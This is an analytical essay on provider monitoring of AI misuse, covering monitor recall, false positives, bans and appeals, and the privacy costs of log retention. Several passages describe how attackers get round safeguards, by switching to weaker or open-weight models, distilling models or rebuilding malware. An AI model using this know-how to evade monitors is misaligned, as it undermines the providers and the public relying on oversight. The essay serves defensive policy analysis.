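### How to measure what the monitor misses

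The most direct test would be to have outside testers open accounts without telling the monitoring staff and act out realistic misuse, using harmless substitutes for any dangerous material. If the monitor flagged 45 of 60 testers, its estimated recall would be 75%. With so few cases, the true figure for misuse of that kind could plausibly lie between about 63% and 84%.

The testers should report separate results for different kinds of misuse, because a monitor that catches clumsy hackers may still miss patient ones. They should also record whether each flag came before the final harmful step and how staff responded. If the vaccine laboratory agrees, a real employee with approved access could follow a script based on the technician's plan. A few senior people would need to know about the test so that they could stop it before anyone called the police.

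Planted users can only test for misuse that the testers have thought of. Independent discoveries can help with the rest. Suppose outside researchers find 50 malicious accounts on a service, and the provider's records show that it had already flagged 20 of them. That suggests a recall of about 40%. Ecologists estimate animal populations in a similar way, by catching animals twice and counting how many appear in both catches:

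estimated total = provider's count × outsiders' count ÷ number found by both

If the provider had flagged 800 malicious accounts altogether, the estimated total would be 800 × 50 ÷ 20, or 2,000. The formula is accurate only if being found by one party does not make an account more likely to be found by the other. Careless users are probably easier for both to find, so the true total would tend to be higher than estimated, and the recall lower.

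Auditors could also search the traffic that the monitor did not flag. Reading it at random would be slow. If one unflagged session in 10,000 were harmful, an auditor would have to read about 10,000 sessions to find one. Reading a larger share of the sessions that scored just below the threshold would be more efficient, though auditors would then have to adjust their estimate of how much misuse the monitor missed to account for the uneven sampling. In a targeted search of this general kind, Anthropic examined 30 days of activity linked to institutions in adversarial states and found about 35 research efforts, mostly ordinary civilian science. To estimate recall from such a search, an auditor would need to know how many of the worrying projects the monitor had already flagged. No search of stored records can cover customers with zero data retention.

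### Will serious offenders use unmonitored models?

Monitors with better recall would still miss people who use models that nobody monitors. Rescorla (2026), in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, argues that preventing sophisticated users from misusing AI is impractical because they can turn to open models. Cisco Talos has already seen one attacker abandon a model with safeguards for an uncensored version, which completed the task. A Chinese researcher who used Claude to build software for jamming air defences was also running a model on an internal network.

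Yet other offenders went to great trouble to use the monitored models. The operator of the chikungunya platform came back after a ban, and a Russian-speaking criminal attacked about 30 AI companies in four days, trying to reach an unreleased Claude model and failing in more than a dozen ways. Such efforts would make little sense if a free open-weight model were just as useful. But providers see only the people who still try to use their models, and someone who switched to an open-weight one a year ago would not appear in a threat report.

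Safeguards can also push people towards weaker or less protected commercial models. One researcher spent weeks using Claude to plan experiments on adapting bird flu to mammals. Classifiers on stronger models blocked this work, so the researcher used two of Anthropic's weakest models. Anthropic judged that the two models provided mainly clerical help. The Chinese company Zhipu gave up trying to copy Fable's cybersecurity abilities, then switched to an older Claude model and another American company's best model because it thought their safeguards were weaker. The effect of one provider's safeguards therefore depends partly on what its competitors allow.

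The main reply to the displacement argument is that open-weight models are less capable. Rescorla, citing an index that combines many tests, says the best Chinese models, which are also the best open-weight ones, have historically lagged the leading models by around six months to a year. However, some measurements show recent models such as GLM 5.2 and Kimi K3 competing with the leaders on particular tasks, so an average lag could overstate how long an attacker would wait for the one ability they need.

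On those figures, monitoring mostly delays misuse. An open-weight model might gain a dangerous ability six to twelve months after a monitored model does. The owners of vulnerable software could use those months to find and repair its flaws. The delay would help much less against a threat that takes several years to prepare for.

Distillation, which copies a model by training another on its answers, could shorten the delay. Anthropic reports that distilling a frontier model can give the copy dangerous biological or hacking abilities even when the answers contain little about those subjects, and that the original's safeguards do not carry over. Anthropic has a commercial interest in stopping competitors from copying Claude, but if the report is right, catching the copiers helps preserve the frontier models' lead, which the reply to displacement depends on.

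### Defending the target

Because open models will remain available, Rescorla recommends concentrating on the downstream effects of misuse. Gambit found evidence that the attackers in Mexico had exploited at least 20 vulnerabilities. Fixing those would have hindered the attack whichever model they used. The hacking operations in Anthropic's September report also used familiar openings, such as stolen passwords and devices that nobody had updated, and none relied on an entirely new technique.

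They did work much faster, completing some breaches in two or three hours. One Russian espionage group had agents that automatically rebuilt its malware whenever security software recognised it. Defences that depend on recognising known malware will therefore delay attackers less than before. Guru and colleagues want organisations to repair flaws sooner after discovering them and to be less tolerant of insecure software.

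Biological targets are much harder to repair. DNA sellers can screen their orders, but the technician may not need to order anything, because the laboratory already works with viruses. Once the optimiser has given its help, the best defence may be the laboratory's own control over its samples and equipment. A colleague who asked why a virus was missing from the freezer could interrupt the plan even if the technician had used an open-weight model at home.

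## How many innocent users are flagged, and what response does a flag justify?

A provider may have millions of users, nearly all of them innocent, so even a monitor that wrongly flags a very small share of them can flag far more innocent people than malicious ones. How the provider should respond to a flag depends on how likely the flag is to be correct.

### From error rates to precision

Suppose a service has 10 million users, of whom 100 are malicious. Its monitor has a recall of 90%, so it flags 90 of the 100. It has a false positive rate of 0.1%, so it also flags about 10,000 of the 9,999,900 innocent users. Only 90 of roughly 10,090 flags are correct, a precision of about 0.9%.

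The general formula is another form of Bayes' rule:

precision = (base rate × recall) ÷ [(base rate × recall) + ((1 − base rate) × false positive rate)]

The numerator is the share of all users who are malicious and flagged, and the denominator is the share who are flagged, whether malicious or innocent.

When malicious users are this rare, the false positive rate matters much more than recall. Even if a monitor caught all 100, only 1% of its flags would be correct. To make half the flags correct, the provider would have to cut the false positive rate to about 0.0009%, or nine innocent users in a million.

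A precision of 0.9% is far too low to justify an accusation, but the flags are still useful. A flag raises the chance that a user is malicious from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 112, and the provider can concentrate on about 10,000 people instead of 10 million.

Suppose a second review upholds the flags on 90% of the flagged malicious users and 1% of the flagged innocent ones. That leaves 81 malicious users and about 100 innocent ones, so precision rises to about 45%. But the two stages together miss 19 of the 100 malicious users.

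The 45% is probably optimistic, because the two stages are likely to make some of the same mistakes. A reviewer might clear 99% of ordinary users, but the monitor sends for review the users who most resemble attackers, such as virologists and security testers. Suppose 1,000 of the 10,000 innocent people do work so similar to an attack that the reviewer keeps half of them flagged, along with 1% of the other 9,000. Then 590 innocent people remain alongside the 81 guilty ones, and precision is 12%.

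There is some evidence that AI monitors share weaknesses. With most of the models that Pramod and colleagues tested, monitors wrongly flagged many conversations in which the agent had refused to help. The monitors may not have flagged the same conversations, but a provider can't assume that a second company's model will correct the first one's errors. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) describes the company's classifiers as Claude models, each prompted or specially trained to look for a particular kind of harm. Running many classifiers at once also adds to the false alarms, since ten that each wrongly flag 0.1% of users could together wrongly flag up to 1%.

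A second review is most useful when it uses evidence the first did not. A reviewer who rereads a virologist's questions may only repeat the original suspicion, whereas a call to the laboratory could confirm that the project exists.

### What published test scores imply

Magnet tracks the harmful components a user has obtained. Isak and Dressman describe their test of it as balanced, which supports the earlier estimate of 168 attacks and 168 innocent cases. On that estimate, Magnet's scores imply six false alarms, a false positive rate of about 3.6%.

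In the test, about 95% of Magnet's flags were correct. With the same error rates and one malicious user in 100,000, about one flag in 4,800 would be correct, a precision of about 0.02%. The table shows how precision changes with the base rate for Magnet and for the more accurate monitor in the earlier example.

| Malicious share of users | Precision at Magnet's test rates | Precision at 90% recall and a 0.1% false positive rate |
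|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 95.5% | 99.9% |
| 1 in 100 | 17.5% | 90% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2.1% | 47% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.02% | 0.9% |

Each column describes a single monitor with fixed accuracy. Researchers fill their tests with attacks because they need enough to measure recall. If Isak and Dressman had tested 168 attacks at a base rate of one in 100,000, they would also have needed nearly 17 million innocent cases.

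Pramod and colleagues avoid F1 for this reason and compare monitors by their recall within the 10% limit on false positives. A 10% false positive rate would be very high on a real service. If one transcript in 100,000 were harmful, only about 0.01% of the transcripts flagged by even their monitor with 95.6% recall would be harmful. They warn that the monitors' good scores are not evidence that the monitors are ready to block real traffic.

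A small test also cannot establish that a false positive rate is very low. If a detector raised no false alarms on 168 innocent cases, its true rate could still plausibly be almost 2%. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 innocent cases with no false alarms. Those cases should include many from security testers and virologists, because a detector that never flags everyday requests such as holiday planning may still flag half the researchers in a laboratory.

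It also matters whether a published rate counts requests or people. The final version of Anthropic's two-stage classifier refused 0.05% of live traffic. If refusals were random, someone who sent 1,000 requests would have a 39% chance of at least one refusal. In practice, people who work with sensitive subjects are probably refused repeatedly, and most other users are probably never refused.

Nobody knows the true base rate of misuse, and it must vary by type. Spammers and fraudsters are presumably far more common than people who want to start a pandemic. A provider could therefore be right about most of the users it flags for spam and wrong about nearly everyone it flags for biological weapons.

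### What bans and appeals reveal

Anthropic publishes the number of accounts it bans. It banned 1.1 million in the second half of 2024 (Anthropic, 2025), 690,000 in the first half of 2025, and 1.45 million in the second half of 2025 (Anthropic, 2026). The latest figure, for the first half of 2026, is 11.4 million.

| Period | Bans | Appeals | Reversals | Reversals per appeal | Reversals per ban |
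|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% | 0.14% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 2.9% | 0.14% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% | 0.12% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% | 0.37% |

Between the last two periods, bans increased almost eightfold and reversals about 25-fold. A larger share of the bans may have been mistaken, or Anthropic may have become more willing to admit mistakes, but the totals are not enough to tell which.

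Neither of the last two columns gives the monitor's false positive rate, as a hypothetical example shows. A provider has 100 million innocent users and bans a million accounts, 100,000 of which belong to innocent users. Of these innocent users, 20,000 appeal, as do 10,000 guilty ones. The provider reverses 5,000 bans, all on innocent users.

- Reversals per appeal are 5,000 out of 30,000, or 16.7%.
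- Reversals per ban are 5,000 out of a million, or 0.5%.
- The share of bans that were wrong is 100,000 out of a million, or 10%.
- The false positive rate is 100,000 out of 100 million innocent users, or 0.1%.

The number of reversals per appeal leaves out everyone who did not appeal. Some innocent people give up or open an account elsewhere, and someone running thousands of fake accounts may not appeal any of the bans. The number of reversals per ban treats every unappealed ban as correct. Both figures also depend on the appeals staff being right, and neither includes the innocent users who were never banned, who must be counted when calculating the false positive rate.

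A company can correctly ban a user under its own rules even if the user didn't want to harm anyone. Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals* lists opening an account from an unsupported location and breaking the terms of service among its reasons for bans. Meduza's *Claude users say their accounts were banned after verification* (2026) covers people who lost access after showing Russian documents, a group that may include no attackers.

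The latest figures show only that Anthropic overturned about 42,000 bans. It could estimate the share of wrong bans much better by picking several thousand bans at random and investigating them from scratch, whether or not the users had appealed.

### Choosing a response

After a flag, a provider has more choices than ignoring it or closing the account. For each response, it can compare the good it would do if the user is malicious with the damage it would do if the user is innocent. Acting is better than doing nothing when:

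p × H > (1 − p) × C

Here *p* is the probability that the user is malicious, *H* is the harm the response would avert if so, and *C* is the cost of imposing it on an innocent user. Rearranging the formula gives the lowest probability at which the response is worthwhile:

p > C ÷ (C + H)

The next table applies the rule to a moderately serious crime, such as stealing a company's customer records. The values of H and C are invented, and one unit is how bad it is for an innocent user to lose an hour's work. The last two columns give the expected net benefit at the probabilities from the earlier example, 0.9% after one flag and 45% after a second review.

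| Response | Harm averted (H) | Cost of a mistake (C) | Worthwhile above | Net benefit at 0.9% | Net benefit at 45% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra automated check | 1,000 | 0.1 | 0.01% | 9 | 450 |
| Weaker model | 4,000 | 2 | 0.05% | 34 | 1,799 |
| Human review, with the request on hold | 6,000 | 10 | 0.17% | 44 | 2,695 |
| Suspension | 8,000 | 200 | 2.4% | −126 | 3,490 |

After one flag, human review is the best response, and suspension would do more harm than good. Suspension becomes the best response if the review raises the probability of misuse to 45%. Suspending everyone after their first flag would avert 720,000 units of harm but cause innocent people about 2 million. Reviewing everyone first, then suspending the 181 who remain under suspicion, would avert 648,000 units and cause about 120,000.

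H is the harm that a response prevents, which may be much less than the harm the user intends. Suspension prevents little if the user has a second account ready or can finish the job with an open-weight model. C can be larger than it looks. If a reviewer phones the laboratory about an innocent technician, the call might damage the technician's career more than a week without the optimiser would.

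If all the values of H were 100 times larger, the rule would favour suspension above a probability of 0.025%, and the provider could justify suspending all 10,090 people after a single flag. Suspension would then be better than doing nothing, but blocking help with viruses while somebody investigates might avert nearly as much harm and would let innocent users carry on with their other work. With harms this large, the provider also has good reason to pay for enough reviewers to settle each case within hours.

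A 45% chance of guilt seems too low to justify a permanent ban. If a ban made an innocent person lose their job, the harm might be 20,000 units, and on the table's figures a ban would then require a probability of guilt above 71%. A short suspension is easier to defend, as a precaution rather than a punishment, provided it ends promptly when the evidence does not hold up.

OpenAI already responds to flags in several ways. It may hold back an answer while its software runs another check, and it shows the user a notice, which it says does not by itself mean they broke a rule. If an account sends many requests that look risky, OpenAI may temporarily check everything that account sends to certain models, even on unrelated subjects. It may offer users who don't want to wait a retry with GPT-5.6 Luna, a faster and less capable model.

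With an earlier model, GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI automatically sent suspicious traffic to the older GPT-5.2. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* says that only a test version of its command-line tool notified users at first, though the company promised to extend the notices within days. A mistaken flag does more harm when the user isn't told about the switch, because a defender who doesn't know that a weaker model checked their code may trust the check too much and has no reason to complain.

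OpenAI's harsher responses can also be temporary. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* refers to a seven-day period of limited access and tells customers to contact support if they need full access back sooner. An end date limits the harm to a wrongly flagged user even if nobody notices the mistake.

### Learning which response works

A provider would usually have to guess the values of H and C in the rule. Meta has built a system that learns them for a much more common kind of abuse. Wilson, Goh and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Response Optimization*, argue that a service should focus on choosing the best action rather than labelling people correctly. If blocking is the only action available, moving the threshold to reduce abuse also means blocking more innocent users. Adding milder actions may let the service reduce abuse without making things worse for them.

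Their system deals with scraping, the automated copying of data from social networks. For each suspicious account, it predicts how much scraping, how many days of normal use and how many bug reports would follow each available action. It weights these outcomes by importance and selects the action with the best total. The predictions include some random variation, so the system sometimes tries an action whose effects are uncertain and learns from the result. Other software adjusts the weights to keep the overall burden on users within a set limit.

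Meta tested it on Instagram for two weeks in 2023, with about 546,000 accounts in each of two groups. In one group, a simple rule disabled accounts with a high enough score and left the rest alone. In the other, the new system could also choose milder actions, such as showing a warning, setting a puzzle that is hard for software to solve, or making the user sign in again. Scraping was 59% lower in that group, and people used their accounts on 1.4% more days. The milder actions presumably let the system act when the evidence was too weak to justify disabling an account.

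The reduction on Facebook was only 4.5%. Facebook's existing rules were more sophisticated, since they could send an account through a recovery procedure instead of disabling it. The engineers had also put less work into adapting the new system.

The system could also correct some of its own mistakes. When a software bug left people stuck in a check that required a photograph of their face, the effect on normal use showed up in the data, and the system stopped choosing that check within two days. The engineers also noticed that the system was treating people on Instagram's mobile website too harshly, so they made it count lost activity among those people as a harm. Activity on the mobile site rose by 68% and scraping fell by 12%, although this was a comparison of one week with another rather than a controlled experiment.

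An AI provider could use this approach for spam or fraud, which are common enough to produce plenty of data. It could not use it to learn the best response to a pandemic plot, because such plots are very rare and testing a lenient response would be reckless. Meta also had a much easier starting point, because 90% of flags were correct at the thresholds it used to choose accounts, compared with 0.9% in the example above.

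Wilson and colleagues also point out that minimising the total harm to everyone does little to protect the few innocent people who use a social network so heavily that they look like software, because treating them badly hardly changes the total. Virologists and security testers may be in the same position on an AI service. A provider should measure the errors that affect them separately, because the average could be excellent even if the service is almost unusable for them.

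### Who bears the mistakes?

In April 2026, Anthropic suspended more than 60 accounts at Belo, a Latin American company with an app for currency exchange and international transfers. Financial Express' *Claude 'takes down' fintech startup as Anthropic suspends over 60 accounts* quotes the notice, in which Anthropic wrote that its automated systems had found many signs of policy violations and that its team had reviewed them. Anthropic did not name the policy. Belo's employees lost access to their past conversations and Claude's connections to their other software.

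Belo's chief technology officer, Pato Molina, complained on X in a post that spread widely. More than 15 hours later, Anthropic restored the accounts and apologised, according to Mint's *Fintech CTO slams Anthropic over mass Claude suspensions*. Molina called the suspension a false positive. If that is right, the human review had repeated the software's mistake. OECD's *Anthropic's Claude AI Wrongly Suspends Fintech Firm's Accounts, Disrupting Operations* (2026) records the suspension as an AI incident because it disrupted the company's operations.

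In *Anthropic bans orgs without warning*, alpinisme, an anonymous employee of an agricultural technology company, described a similar suspension of about 70 people. The employee received an email with a link to a personal appeal form and tried to remember what they had done wrong. They did not realise that Anthropic had suspended the whole organisation until they talked to colleagues. The organisation's administrators had received no warning either.

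Suspending an organisation needs much stronger evidence than suspending one person. On the figures in the response table, suspending 60 innocent people would do 12,000 units of harm, compared with 200 for one person. If only one of the 60 could be malicious, suspending them all would avert the same 8,000 units of harm as suspending that person alone, so the provider should be at least 60% sure of misuse before suspending the organisation, compared with 2.4% for one person. If the provider can tell employees apart, it can restrict the one it suspects and let the others continue.

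Security workers are also at particular risk of being wrongly flagged because their ordinary vocabulary resembles an attacker's. In the forum post *Cyber Abuse deactivation appears to be a classifier false positive*, a recruiter reported losing a ChatGPT account for "Cyber Abuse" after pasting in the résumés of people applying for jobs as authorised attackers. The recruiter appealed and received a standard rejection, which warned that OpenAI would consider no more requests. This is only the recruiter's account, but a classifier could easily confuse a description of someone's hacking experience with a request for help with hacking.

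Milder responses can do serious damage at a bad moment. Cisco Talos' *The safety penalty* says that when a model refuses to untangle malicious code, a defender has to do it by hand while the attack continues. The table's figure of two units for a weaker model could therefore be far too low for a hospital under cyberattack.

Small delays can add up for biologists. A virologist may send OpenAI dozens of risky-looking requests in an ordinary week, and OpenAI's account-level checks can then slow down unrelated work too. Each new risky-looking request can prolong the checks, so a busy virologist might rarely be free of them.

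A fault in the monitor can affect many people at once. In *Suspended from Antigravity & Gemini Code Assist*, a post on Google's developer forum, vrbarros asked for help after losing access to Google's programming tools. They suspected the cause was a browser extension that tracked their usage limits. The reply announced an automated reinstatement of all affected accounts. When a provider finds such an error, it should restore everyone affected without waiting for them to appeal.

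### What a fair appeal requires

The campaign site No AI Lockout asks that an appeal bring a real review, a real reason and a way to regain the account. It points out that a successful public complaint does not prove that the appeal system works. A Belo executive's post went viral, but most people who lose an account can turn only to the provider.

Someone who wants to appeal needs to know what they are accused of doing. The recruiter knew that the problem was "Cyber Abuse" and could guess that the résumés had caused it, whereas Molina had no idea which policy Belo had broken. Providers have good reason to keep some details secret, because a malicious user could use a full explanation to avoid the next flag. But they could name the rule and the conversation or dates concerned without revealing the score or the threshold.

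The person deciding the appeal should not be the one who approved the suspension, and should consider evidence that the monitor never had, such as a security tester's contract or confirmation of a virologist's project from their employer. Otherwise the appeal is likely to repeat the original mistake. The reviewer also needs the authority to restore the account and correct the record of the violation, or the same history may trigger another flag.

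Appeals should be answered quickly because an innocent person loses more with each day of waiting. Anthropic promises to reply as soon as it can but sets no deadline. It lets people with individual accounts export their data after a ban for violating its usage policy, which reduces the harm while they wait. Organisations need a separate process that notifies the administrator and lets one appeal cover all their users.

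Reviewing appeals properly would take a lot of work. If each of the 398,000 appeals to Anthropic in the first half of 2026 took 15 minutes to review, the work would occupy about 110 full-time staff. The provider could decide obvious cases faster and spend longer on those where a mistake would be especially harmful, such as the suspension of a hospital or a whole company.

A generous appeals process will also restore access for some malicious users. The vaccine technician could submit a real employment contract and an accurate description of the laboratory's research, and the laboratory would confirm both. To learn more, the reviewer would have to ask the laboratory whether anyone had approved the work in the flagged request, which would mean showing the employer what the technician had written.

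## What privacy does monitoring cost, and how far can design reduce that cost?

A monitor can flag an innocent virologist for asking the same questions as the technician. If the provider shows the conversation to the laboratory that employs the virologist, the laboratory may clear the virologist within an hour, but by then it has read everything else in the conversation too. People can lose privacy in this way even when monitoring works as intended and nobody loses an account.

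### Four different costs

The provider stores what people type. A thief can steal a stored conversation, and a court can demand it, even if nobody at the company ever opened it.

Staff read some of what the provider stores. Companies often remove the user's name first, but Tom's Guide's *Real people at AI companies may be reading your private chats* points out that a chat about a diagnosis or a dispute at work can still contain personal information.

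The provider also attaches an identity to people's questions. Asking about an illness from a verified account adds the question to a file under the user's name, whereas reading about it in a library usually leaves no record. The hashed "safety identifiers" that OpenAI recommends to businesses reduce this loss of privacy but don't eliminate it. Unless the business added a secret value before hashing, anyone who suspects a particular person can hash that person's email address and look for a match.

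Finally, users censor themselves, even those whom no monitor ever flags. This self-censorship depends more on what users believe about the monitoring than on what the provider does, so better encryption may not reduce it among people who have never heard of the encryption or don't trust it.

### Do people ask less when they think someone is watching?

The best-known evidence comes from Wikipedia. In June 2013, newspapers began to publish Edward Snowden's documents about mass surveillance by the US National Security Agency. In *Chilling Effects*, Jonathon Penney (2016) studied monthly views of 48 Wikipedia articles on subjects such as al-Qaeda and dirty bombs. He chose the articles using a list of terms that the US Department of Homeland Security tracked on social media. He used an *interrupted time series*, which fits a trend to the months before an event and tests whether the level or slope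 changes afterwards.

Views had risen to about 3 million a month, but within two months they fell by roughly a quarter, to about 2.2 million, and the rising trend became a falling one. Views of a comparison group of articles about US security agencies fell much less.

The timing fits self-censorship, but other causes could produce a similar drop. The Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013 may have raised interest in terrorism just before the revelations, and that interest would have faded anyway. Comparison with articles about government departments only partly corrects for this, because a bombing probably sends more readers to articles about terrorism. Page views also don't show who stayed away, or whether they read about the subject somewhere else. *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior* (Marthews and Tucker, 2017) found a smaller decline in Google searches for terms that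 people thought might get them into trouble, which makes a real effect more believable but leaves its size uncertain.

Evidence about AI users is thinner. Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2024), in *"It's a Fair Game", or Is It?*, interviewed 19 people who used AI chatbots. Some avoided tasks that needed personal data, and others removed or falsified details before typing. Nineteen interviews can't show how common this is, and their worry was about data in general, not misuse monitoring. A provider could measure the effect of monitoring by showing a prominent notice about it to a random half of new users, then comparing how often the two groups ask about sensitive but innocent subjects.

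Self-censorship could also make a monitor look better than it is. Suppose 1,000 innocent people and one malicious user ask about viruses, and the monitor flags the malicious user and 1% of the others. One flag in 11 is correct, a precision of about 9%. If self-censorship stops half the innocent people from asking, precision rises to about 17%, although the monitor has not improved and 500 people have gone without answers.

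### The dispute over 30 days of logs

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic began to require 30 days of data retention from organisations that used its most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including organisations that had zero data retention for everything else. Anthropic argued that some attacks become visible only across many requests. Consumers saw no change, because the company already kept their conversations.

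Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives no employee access to this material by default. A small group of approved reviewers can open a conversation through a controlled route, for example after software has flagged it, and the system records each access in a log that they cannot alter. The system deletes the data after 30 days unless software has flagged it or the law requires Anthropic to keep it.

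Those rules restrict reading, but many customers objected to the storage. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* reported that banks, healthcare providers and law firms had been unable to adopt the models. A bank that gives a new company custody of its data has to notify its own customers and rewrite contracts. Some organisations must also follow rules about who may see legally privileged documents or drug-safety reports. Their own staff have the training and clearance to read these, but Anthropic's reviewers do not. According to Help Net Security, these customers accepted review but objected to Anthropic's staff doing it.

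In an August risk report, Anthropic had predicted that the rule would be unpopular and could damage its business, "especially if competitors do not follow" (quoted in Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*).

OpenAI instead promised on 19 August to keep offering zero data retention, and previewed a system called Private Safety Processing in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026). According to The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*, the Wall Street Journal saw this as an attempt to win over Anthropic's unhappy customers.

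Less than two weeks later, on 1 September, Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which would keep the logs in storage that the customer controls. It also gave eligible customers zero data retention on Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 until the new system was ready. This concession is hard to reconcile with the case for the June rule. If nobody can detect the most sophisticated attacks without stored data, Anthropic was accepting that it might miss such attacks through these customers for several months, although it kept its real-time classifiers running. Anthropic's *Covered Models* limits the arrangement mainly to customers' internal business applications and lets the company withdraw it in response to misuse, so Anthropic presumably considered these customers a low risk.

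Enterprise Frontier Safeguards entered public beta on 23 November, with support for Microsoft's cloud still to come. The 30-day requirement remains and now also covers Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, but customers in the beta can meet it with their own storage. OpenAI began rolling out Private Safety Processing in September, according to the Russian-language article *OpenAI тестирует ИИ с защитой корпоративных запросов прямо во время обработки*. OpenAI had also promised a technical paper that month but does not appear to have published one. Without it, outsiders have little way to tell how the system finds patterns or how often it is wrong.

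### Where the data goes

Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026) and Abdullahi, in *Anthropic’s Claude Misuse Beta*, describe how Anthropic's system handles a conversation:

1. The customer sets up storage in its own Amazon or Google cloud account, with its own encryption keys, access rules and audit log.
2. When someone uses Claude, the system writes an encrypted record to that storage and promptly deletes its temporary copy.
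3. Automated software examines the stored records for patterns across requests. For customers who use Claude through Amazon Bedrock or Google's own service, the cloud company runs this software.
4. If the software finds a worrying pattern, it creates a "Safety Case". This gives the category of harm, the status of the case and reference numbers for the conversations, but not their content.
5. The customer's security team reviews the conversations and reports back to Anthropic. On Anthropic's own platform, Abdullahi advises customers to plan for a response within seven calendar days.

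The customer owns the storage, but Exame's *Empresas poderão usar o Claude sem deixar dados com a Anthropic* (2026) says that the records, which can include prompts, responses and the model's reasoning, are in a protected format that the customer's own staff cannot read directly. To investigate a Safety Case, the security team presumably needs either its own logs or an authorised way to unlock the flagged conversations.

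Anthropic said in September that flags would go directly to the customer. By November, according to Metz in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*, the company would also receive an alert, but without access to the related data. The alert gives Anthropic some warning if the customer itself is misusing the model.

The beta covers requests sent through Anthropic's main programming interface from a workspace the customer has set up for it, but not uploaded files, batch job results, or sessions of Claude Managed Agents (Anthropic's hosted agents). A company could easily assume that Anthropic holds none of its data when some of it is still on Anthropic's servers.

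OpenAI's system can read content from the customer's own infrastructure. OpenAI is also developing an option in which it stores the content, encrypted with keys that the customer controls. Software looks for patterns across related interactions. For example, a user might ask about a weakness in a company's software, then ask in another conversation which security tools can detect an intruder. The customer receives the full alert, while OpenAI receives only its category and severity, and decides whether to act. OpenAI's *pacing our model development* adds that the software can discard the data after analysing it and keep only these narrow signals.

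| | Anthropic's 30-day rule | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | Private Safety Processing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the data sits | With Anthropic or the cloud company | Customer's cloud storage | Customer's infrastructure, or OpenAI's storage |
| Who controls the keys | Anthropic or the cloud company, with customer keys as an option | Customer | Customer, if OpenAI stores the data |
| Who receives a flag | Anthropic | Customer, with a limited alert to Anthropic | Customer, with category and severity to OpenAI |
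| Who can read the flagged content | Approved reviewers | Customer's staff | Customer's staff, and OpenAI if the customer shares it |

OpenAI makes one exception to its promise. US law requires the company to report apparent child sexual abuse material, so it keeps images that its software flags as such and has people review them, even for customers with zero data retention.

A provider could considerably reduce the privacy lost through storage by discarding conversations and keeping only the monitor's conclusions. Magnet, the detector that records which components of a harmful project a user has obtained, is well suited to this, because a provider could keep its ones and zeros for a year without keeping unrelated personal details. But if experts later added a harm to the list of harms to detect, the provider could not check old conversations for it, and a wrongly flagged user might have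 no transcript to prove the mistake.

### What the customer's keys protect

Customers who hold the encryption keys can't shut the provider out completely, because software has to decrypt text before checking it for misuse. For example, in *Set up CMEK with AWS KMS*, Anthropic's instructions for a separate feature, the customer creates a key in its Amazon account and then gives Anthropic access to it.

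The customer still gains a good deal. Someone who steals the stored files cannot read them without the key, and the customer can see when software uses the key and can withdraw access. But while access lasts, the customer has to trust the provider's software to do only what the provider has promised. The customer also has to trust the computers that run the model, since these normally handle the prompt in readable form.

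*Confidential computing* reduces the need for this trust. Ordinary encryption protects data in storage and as it crosses a network, but a computer normally decrypts the data to work on it, and an administrator with enough control over the machine could then read it. Confidential computing uses chips that isolate and encrypt part of the computer's memory. The program running in that part can read the data, but the machine's operating system and administrators cannot.

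A customer also needs to know that the sealed area exists and which program is running there. *Remote attestation* provides evidence of both:

1. The chip calculates a hash of the program it has loaded. The hash works as a fingerprint, because changing even one character of the program would change it.
2. The chip signs the fingerprint with a secret key that comes from the manufacturer.
3. The customer's computer checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with the one it expects.
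4. If both are right, the customer's computer sends the data, encrypted so that only the program in the sealed area can read it.

OpenAI is testing this approach as Private Inference, which would hide prompts and responses from the company even while the model is working on them. *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced the test with a small group of businesses on 25 November. OpenAI had not yet disclosed the technical details, according to IT之家's *迈出“全民隐私智能”第一步*. A misuse classifier could run in the same sealed area as the model and release only a category and a severity.

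In attestation, a matching fingerprint shows that the expected program is running, but not that the program is harmless or accurate. Software that searched for trade secrets instead of weapons would also pass if the customer expected its fingerprint. Somebody therefore has to inspect the program first. With most security software, the provider could publish the code for everyone to inspect, but publishing a misuse classifier would let attackers practise against it in private. An independent auditor could instead inspect the classifier confidentially and vouch for its fingerprint, but customers would then have to trust the auditor.

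They would also be trusting the chip. Researchers have extracted secrets from several kinds of sealed hardware, sometimes by tampering with the machine itself, which a cloud company or one of its employees may be able to do.

Updates make this harder to maintain. Each time a provider retrained a classifier, the new version would have a new fingerprint. If customers insisted on a fresh audit every time, they might spend weeks with an outdated monitor, but if they accepted every update automatically, the attestation would protect them much less.

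*Improving Safety with Privacy*, the summary of a conference talk by Tetali, the OpenAI engineer who leads this work, argues that such technology can improve both safety and privacy, and that it offers stronger guarantees than a written policy. The summary also lists appeals and incidents among the unsolved problems. If an agent breaks into a hospital's network and nobody at the provider can open the only record of its instructions, investigators will need the customer's help to find out what happened.

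### Who checks the flag?

Sending alerts to the customer works well when the customer is honest. Under Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, the vaccine laboratory would receive the Safety Case about the technician and could compare the flagged conversations with the work it had assigned. Alerting the customer also works when a password has been stolen, since the account's owner can usually find out quickly whether an employee sent the requests.

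An answer that takes a week may come soon enough to stop a virus project that takes months, but not an AI-assisted break-in that takes hours. For fast attacks, the customer depends on the real-time classifiers and a security team that reads its alerts promptly.

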